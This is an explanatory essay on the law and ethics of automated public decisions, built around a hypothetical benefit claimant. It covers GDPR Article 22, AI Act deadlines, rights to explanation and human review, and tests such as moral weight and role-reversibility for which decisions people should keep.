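The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to understand the result. Telling someone how much a change in her data would have changed the outcome may be enough. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

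Suppose a successful claim needs 60 points and Marta scored 52. The council could tell her that the system recorded her as able to walk 200 metres, and that she would have scored 64 if it had recorded less than 50. She can walk only 40 metres, so she would know what to correct.

If the recorded distance was right but Marta thinks pain should count as much as distance, the same letter explains why she lost but doesn't help her win. The council also chooses which explanation to give. Marta might equally have passed if the system had recorded that she lived alone or could not climb stairs. If the letter mentioned only walking, she could remain unaware of a mistake in the record of whether she can climb stairs.

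### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the council to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell Marta that it is using a high-risk system in a decision about her.

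None of this applies to the council yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The town might have until 2 August 2030 if its system is already in use before the new rules begin and the design doesn't change significantly. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists that date as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

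Russ Wilcox, the founder of an AI company, writes in *The Writ and the Machine* (2026) that the EU postponed duties that needed elaborate machinery but kept the dates for duties owed to a person at the point of use. That is true of the rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI, but the EU also postponed the notice that Marta would get under Article 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include that article. Digital Policy Alert also lists the right to this notice among the provisions with new dates.

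The AI Act's *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a separate right to an explanation. The organisation using a high-risk system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can apply even if the system did not decide alone. But it applies only where EU law does not already give the person such a right. AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when someone cannot get an explanation under the GDPR.

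The two laws complement each other quite well in Marta's case. She can ask for an explanation under the GDPR if the officer signs whatever the system recommends. If the council proves that the officer really decides, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, but the council has to explain the decision under Article 86 of the AI Act.

It is unclear whether she could use Article 86 before December 2027. The article itself is not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A court may have to decide whether the right can apply before those rules take effect.

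### What Marta can do about the refusal

Assume that nobody reviewed Marta's claim and that a national law authorised the council to automate it.

| What she can demand | From whom | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The council, which has to tell her about the automated decision-making when it collects her data | She learns that she can contest an automated decision |
| Her data and an explanation | The council, normally within a month, or a regulator or court if the council refuses | She can find a mistake and have the council correct it |
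| Human review | The council, under the law that authorised the system | A reviewer can consider new evidence and approve the claim |
| A different decision | A tribunal or court, under the country's benefits law | It can overturn the refusal if she meets the conditions for the benefit |

She would start by asking for her data and an explanation, so that she knows what to argue. If the council says the supplier's trade secrets prevent it from answering, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can examine the material itself.

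Marta's right to human review depends partly on the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 guarantees human intervention only when an organisation relies on a contract or on consent. For decisions that a law authorises, it requires that law to provide "suitable measures". In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on the GDPR's preamble to hold that these measures must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and challenge the decision. According to the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should consider everything relevant, including anything Marta sends in.

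If the reviewer accepts a physiotherapist's letter saying that Marta can walk only 40 metres, her score rises to 64 and she gets the benefit. If the reviewer refuses again, Marta can appeal, but she will need to show that she meets the conditions in benefits law, because the GDPR does not entitle her to €200 a month.

If no law had authorised the system, Marta could win her case about Article 22 and still lose the money. The council might have to decide again with an officer properly involved, but that officer could read the whole file, apply the same 60-point rule and lawfully refuse. In Hohfeld's terms, the GDPR gives Marta claims to information and a fair procedure, and a power to make the council reconsider, but her claim to the money itself has to come from another source.

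Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions that software has made alone, but it no longer requires a person to carry out the review. The original version, from 2018, did. The government soon removed the requirement, and when Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. A Brazilian company may therefore be able to have one program check another. This could still help someone in Marta's position, since a program can recalculate a score from a corrected walking distance, but it would be of little use to someone whose circumstances the program had no way of recording.

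### Who chooses the criteria?

Each of these rights applies after somebody has decided what the system should count. Marta can object that the council recorded the wrong distance, but a reviewer who applies the rules can't decide that walking distance is a poor measure of need. If 200 residents had the same complaint, they could ask for 200 reviews, and no reviewer would have the authority to change the rule.

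The law does restrict the criteria. German law allows companies to use credit scores only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and forbids scores that rely only on addresses. In SCHUFA the CJEU held that laws authorising automated decisions must also require appropriate statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and protection against discrimination. These rules exclude bad criteria but leave many acceptable ones. A threshold of 50 points could be as accurate and unbiased as one of 60, and the choice between them depends on how generous the town wants to be.

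Article 22 does give elected legislators some say in that choice, because the council cannot fully automate Marta's claim without a law that allows it. How much they decide depends on how they write the law. If it lists the conditions for the benefit and how many points each is worth, the software only applies their decision. If it only allows councils to assess need automatically, the supplier's engineer may end up choosing the points.

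Courts can also stop a whole system. Several civil society groups challenged SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for signs of welfare and tax fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because people could not find out how the system worked. The ruling protected everyone whose data SyRI might have used, including people who had never complained. But striking down a system does not give claimants a say in designing its replacement.

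Workers on apps such as those for taxis and food delivery will have somewhat more protection. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) explains that the EU's Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support, so a driver need not prove that software decided alone. The directive also requires a person to make any decision to close a worker's account. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially, which gives workers a chance to discuss the criteria before they affect anyone. The directive requires only consultation, so platforms can still overrule or ignore them. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

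According to Wilcox, a Massachusetts bill would entitle people to know that a system had assessed them, what it had inferred, and how to reach someone with the authority to review the assessment. In the bill's words, this is "a right to visibility, not a right to veto". The bill would also let each town decide whether its schools and departments adopt such systems, and on what terms. Representative Erika Uyterhoeven filed it in August 2026, and Wilcox expects it could take years to progress.

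Most of these laws do not apply to the town's budget. Article 22 covers decisions about a particular person, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting a budget. Marta can demand an explanation and a review if the benefits system wrongly refuses her €200, but she cannot use Article 22 to challenge the cut if the budget system's draft halves the payment for every claimant in the town.

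## Which decisions should people keep, and how?

EU legislators wrote Article 22 of the GDPR to control the use of personal data, so it is a poor guide to which decisions people most need to keep. Some writers have proposed reserving a decision for people if it depends on values rather than facts, if the decider ought to be able to stand in the affected person's place, if someone has to bear its moral weight, or if it sets the purposes by which people judge other decisions. These tests lead to different conclusions about Marta's treatment, a criminal sentence, a benefit claim and the town's budget.

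### Facts and values

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of judgement. He argues that patients would choose an AI at once if it diagnosed cancer more accurately than a doctor, but that no single answer is right about immigration policy, or about whether one neighbour's music matters more than another's quiet. He expects factual work to follow the same course as chess. Computers overtook the best human player in the 1990s. For a while, a good player with a good computer could still beat either alone, but now the best computer wins without human help. He suggests that people could set the rules while machines apply them and send back the hard cases.

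Most decisions involve both facts and values. How far Marta can walk is a fact, but whether walking distance is a good measure of need is a value judgement, and so is the pass mark of 60 points. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, describes a bank whose lending software turns away some people who would have repaid, because the bank cares more about avoiding losses than about judging every applicant correctly. Greater accuracy cannot settle how many good borrowers a bank should turn away. Schneier's test therefore works better for dividing up a decision than for choosing between whole decisions. Under the test, the benefits system would check the distance and the council would set the pass mark.

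Automation can also change which considerations count. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be measured and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A benefits system might count how far a claimant can walk but not their pain, because distance is easier to record.

Schneier's test leaves open whose values should count. Marta's treatment should depend on her own values rather than her surgeon's, and the budget should depend on all the residents' values.

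### Changing places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to become so accurate that catching their errors will no longer be a good reason to keep human judges. They argue for keeping human judges because of "role-reversibility", the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be exposed to such decisions themselves. For example, a juror who convicts a stranger knows that a jury could one day try her. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be put on trial.

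The role-reversibility test excludes some people as well as machines. The councillors use the town's library, but the supplier's engineer lives in another city and will never need it, so the engineer would fail the test and lose control of the budget even if no AI were involved. Role-reversibility is also a matter of degree, since a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to face trial for stealing food.

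Changing places may make judges careful and humane, but engineers could perhaps build an AI judge with both qualities. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility also makes room for mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A court could program a system to shorten the sentences of people who care for young children, but this would be a rule for everyone in that position rather than one person's decision to spare another.

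Discretion lets judges show mercy, which may be worth having, but it also allows prejudice, so defendants do not receive mercy equally. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could serve six months longer. In a later study she found that racial gaps had grown too.

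### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka argues that an AI's decision can wrong someone even if human experts would have reached the same one. She thinks a person facing life in prison, or an insurer's refusal to cover a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from somebody who understands what it will do to their life and takes responsibility for it. She bases this on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone is owed simply as a moral agent. An AI can predict how similar people usually fare, but Susienka doubts that it can take responsibility for a judgement about a particular person.

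She thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something as well. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person has a reason to ask whether the law should be so harsh. If software imposed it, fewer people would have to face that question.

Letting an official override the system may not be enough. An official who only announces the result has not made the judgement her own, and Susienka expects few officials to resist the pressure to agree with it. Officials could become what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

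It is hard to check whether anyone has borne the moral weight of a decision. A conscientious officer may feel it when she refuses her first claim and hardly notice it by her fortieth that week. The test also concerns how an official decides, so a doctor could pass it by agonising over Marta's hip and still ignore what she wants. And many claimants would rather have the right answer from software than a sincere mistake from a person. Susienka accepts part of this. She would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example if their country's courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly.

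### Setting the purposes

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, starts from the engineering problem of how to tell whether an autonomous system is still pursuing the goal people gave it. The system's own records may not be enough. A bibliography, for instance, can look complete even though some of its papers do not exist, and a reader can discover this only by searching elsewhere. Similarly, the budget system's records could show that it gives roads twice the weight of libraries, but not whether the residents still want that.

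They conclude that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise goals, even if machines do nearly everything else. A machine could check mathematical proofs with hardly any human involvement, but AI should only analyse and advise on research agendas, school curricula and public policy. They would also keep a human signature on medical and judicial decisions where the rules require someone to be accountable, provided the signer has the evidence, time and powers needed to refuse.

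OpenAI described its own research in similar terms in September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, it announced a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and said that "people still set our research priorities". If OpenAI's staff could have chosen other priorities, they have jurisdiction over those priorities. But the research may affect millions of people who have no say in them. The staff's control would also shrink if the system drew up a short list of projects and they chose from it, as Marta chose between two of 22 plans.

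A purpose also has to be specific. If the council told the budget system only to improve residents' lives, the system would still decide between the roads and the library. The council could make that choice itself by telling the system to reopen the library by spring and spend no more than 30% on roads.

| | Values rather than facts | Changing places | Moral weight | Setting purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
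| Marta's treatment | Marta weighs pain against risk, and the system estimates both | Marta lives with the result herself | Marta bears it, or a doctor does if the clinic refuses to treat her | Marta decides what the treatment is for |
| A criminal sentence | A judge decides on severity, and the system may estimate the risk of reoffending | A judge or juror could in principle stand trial | A judge has to face the defendant | Legislators set the aims of punishment, and the judge balances them |
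| A benefit claim | The system checks facts, and the council sets the conditions | An officer could become disabled and make a claim | An officer takes responsibility for refusals | The council does this for all claims at once |
| The town's budget | The council sets priorities, and the system works out costs | Councillors use the services they cut | Councillors answer for serious cuts | The council does this every year |

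Under all four tests, people should keep a large part of sentencing. The tests give little reason to have an officer approve a routine benefit claim, because approval brings nobody bad news and the council has already set the conditions. Refusals are different, and they raise the question of what human decisions cost.

### Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one: that it would make decisions more accurate, that people should be able to take part and give reasons, that machines do not consider individuals or give reasons of their own, and that automation has wider social costs. He finds none of them sufficient. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A system is calibrated in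 the statistical sense if, for example, about 80 of every 100 claimants it gives an 80% chance of qualifying actually qualify. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equal treatment.

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into it and found the mistake. Huq argues that one such rescue is not enough reason to give everyone access to an official, because officials also make mistakes and policy should depend on the total number of wrong decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade reviewers to raise grades that were rightly low. It recommends reviewing how the whole system performs as well as individual cases. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, The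 Regulatory Review sums up Huq's position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

Keeping decisions human can do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes. When people chose where to look, they found far fewer. Combining people and AI often gives disappointing results too. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

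But a system can be calibrated only if there is an outcome to predict. Huq accepts that machines should not decide when no measurable outcome fits the decision, or when the decision calls for a morally charged judgement. His objection therefore applies to an officer who rechecks how far Marta can walk, but not to a council that sets the pass mark.

### What 10,000 claims would cost

Invented figures can illustrate Huq's objection. Suppose a region receives 10,000 benefit claims a year. The system would pay 8,000 and refuse 2,000, and it gets 4% of each group wrong. Officers take 30 minutes per claim and get 7% of each group wrong.

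| Who decides | Staff hours | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 0 | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Officers decide every claim | 5,000 | 543 | 157 | 700 |
| Officers decide the 2,000 proposed refusals | 1,000 | 6 | 454 | 460 |

Having officers decide everything takes 5,000 hours of work, about three full-time jobs, and causes 300 more errors. It also wrongly leaves far more people without money, because officers refuse many claimants whom the system would have rightly paid. On these figures, this approach would be very hard to justify.

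Reserving only the proposed refusals for officers takes 1,000 hours of staff time. Officers would correct about 74 of the system's 80 wrong refusals but wrongly pay about 134 people whom it would rightly have refused, making 60 more errors overall. Leaving staff time aside, this is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than 1.8 times as bad as a wrong payment. Many people would accept the extra errors, because a wrong refusal might leave a disabled person unable to wash or dress, while a wrong payment costs taxpayers €200 a month in total. They might also think that anyone who is refused deserves to hear it from a person who has considered the claim.

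The region could spend less by reviewing only the refusals that people appeal against. Officers get 7% of reviews wrong, so reviewing appeals reduces total errors only if the system wrongly refused more than 7% of the people who appeal. Among all refusals, only 4% are wrong. If 360 people appealed and 60 of them had been wrongly refused, officers would spend 180 hours on review, correct 56 mistakes and make 21 new ones. But if only 10 of 310 had been wrongly refused, officers would correct 9 mistakes and still make 21. The second case illustrates Huq's worry, and the region could reduce that risk by helping people who are unlikely to appeal on their own.

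All these benefits disappear if officers copy the system. The region would then pay for 1,000 hours of work and correct hardly any mistakes.

The calculation does not apply to every decision. Judges with different aims can pass different sentences without either making a mistake. Marta may choose a treatment that the clinic's system rates lower, but she bears the consequences herself, so a higher error rate is a weak reason to take the choice away from her. In budgets, working out the sums takes the most work, and the council can leave that to the system while it decides what the money is for.

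### A queue without refusals

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for humanitarian aid. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, so agencies have to choose whom to help first. A machine-learning scheme in Togo that ranked households using mobile phone data missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach. Nowak's system may queue households for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". Staff can veto its proposals, set the weights of its seven criteria and find out why a household has its place in the queue.

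The model is meant to learn those weights from people in many cultures as they work through 27 dilemmas about scarce aid. So far, Nowak has trained it only on an invented population whose preferences he fixed in advance. The model recovered those preferences well enough to pass all 16 of his checks. This is evidence that the method works on such data, but it does not show what real people would choose or whether busy aid workers would use their veto.

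A ban on refusals protects people less than it seems to when money runs out. If an agency has food for 4,000 of 10,000 households and its staff work down the queue, the last 6,000 get nothing, although nobody has rejected them. A veto over the households at the top would not help staff find a family the system had wrongly put at the bottom. They would need to check a sample of low-ranked households and change the ranking weights if many were in the wrong place. The ban would work better for Marta's benefit claim, because the council has to pay everyone who qualifies. Her claim would stay open until an officer decided it, though she might wait a long time.

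### Choosing criteria and keeping skills

Controlling the criteria takes much less time than deciding every case. If the council spent 200 hours a year on the pass mark and the points for each difficulty, that would be just over a minute for each of the region's 10,000 claims, while an officer needs 30 minutes to decide one. For the budget, the council could require the system to produce several drafts with different priorities, and to work out the cost of any amendment within a day. Councillors would then have some control over the options as well as the final vote.

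Rules cannot anticipate every case, so the council would still need people who could judge a case themselves. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Officers who see only proposed refusals would have this problem.

The region could give officers 500 randomly chosen claims a year to decide without seeing the system's answer, which would take 250 hours. On the invented error rates, they would disagree with the system about 52 times, and a careful review should show that the system was wrong in about 19 of these cases and the officers in about 34. This would keep officers in practice and give Huq the measurement of the whole system that he wants. If the council hired finance staff again, they could write one department's budget each year without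 the system. That budget might be worse, and accepting this is part of being able to do without the system.

### Powers that run out

An expiry date makes people decide again whether they want an arrangement. Under a 1977 law, most Texas state agencies shut down after about 12 years unless the legislature renews them. The council could likewise let the budget system do its job for a few years, then stop using it unless they renew the arrangement.

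Li and colleagues have a formula that helps to choose the interval between checks. If each step of a task has at least a probability *p* of going right when the steps before it have, the chance that *L* steps all go right is at least *p* to the power *L*. The longest safe interval is the largest whole number *L* that keeps this figure at or above a chosen target. Suppose each yearly budget has a 95% chance of staying true to the council's priorities. The council could wait 13 years between checks if it accepted a 50% chance of staying on course, but only two years if it wanted 90%. The 95% is hard to know, and the council could estimate it only by checking budgets more often at first.

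An expiry date is useful only if people can accept what happens when the power expires. In 2017 Texas legislators were bargaining over unrelated laws and failed to renew the board that licenses the state's doctors, so the governor had to call a special session. The town's council would be under even more pressure to renew its system, unless it had hired finance staff again.

### Citizens' assemblies

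Councillors may be too busy, or too close to the supplier, to reconsider a system's purposes properly. A citizens' assembly could do this instead. Its members are ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss a question over several weekends. Between 2016 and 2018, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered several issues, including the country's near-total ban on abortion. It recommended lifting the ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

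An assembly could suit decisions about what the town's budget should aim at or how generous its benefits should be. The assembly's members live with the results, so it meets the test of changing places better than a supplier does. It would be a poor way to decide about Marta's hip, because that decision concerns her far more than anyone else.

Assembly members have authorship of their proposals but not necessarily jurisdiction over the decision. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens designed a new voting system for British Columbia. Nearly 58% of voters supported it the next year, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. The town's assembly would also need to choose its own experts and ask its own questions. If an AI system wrote the briefing papers and summarised the discussion, it could influence the result as much as the timetable of votes influenced the councillors'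 choice between the library, the roads and the pool.

### What people want kept human

In surveys, people's views on AI's role depend heavily on the task. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults where AI should play a part. Most were willing to let it help forecast the weather, develop medicines or look for fraud in benefit claims. Most wanted it to have no part in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. These answers fit Schneier's division between facts and values fairly well.

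People are more divided over AI in courts. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans, also in June 2025. Participants read about a tenant and a landlord who each took advice from an AI and then went to court, where another AI settled the dispute without a human judge. When asked whether the benefits of settling disputes this way outweighed the risks, participants gave an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, leaning very slightly towards yes. They most often worried about errors, then about the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The benefits they mentioned most were saving time and money.

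The story concerned a rent dispute, and people may be less comfortable with AI in cases that could lead to prison. Kieslich and colleagues report that in an earlier German survey on 71 uses of AI, people considered having AI decide legal cases risky and of limited benefit to society.

People sometimes want AI because they distrust the humans it would replace. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported giving some legislators' jobs to AI, and suspects that mistrust and social division help explain the result. The German survey gives this explanation little support for courts. Participants who thought AI was fair were more willing to accept its risks, but their views on the fairness of the German legal system made no significant difference.

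None of these surveys told people the downsides of having a human decide. People who want an officer to decide every benefit claim might change their minds if they learned it would mean 463 more wrong refusals. Losing a rent dispute might also change the mind of someone who had been happy to let an AI settle it.

When a decision concerns only one person, institutions can let each person choose how it is made. The clinic could offer Marta a plan from its system or an appointment with a doctor who has not seen that plan, and her neighbour could choose differently. But a tenant who wants a human judge and a landlord who wants an AI cannot both get what they want, and neither can residents who disagree about who should write the budget. They would have to choose one arrangement together, and be able to change it later.
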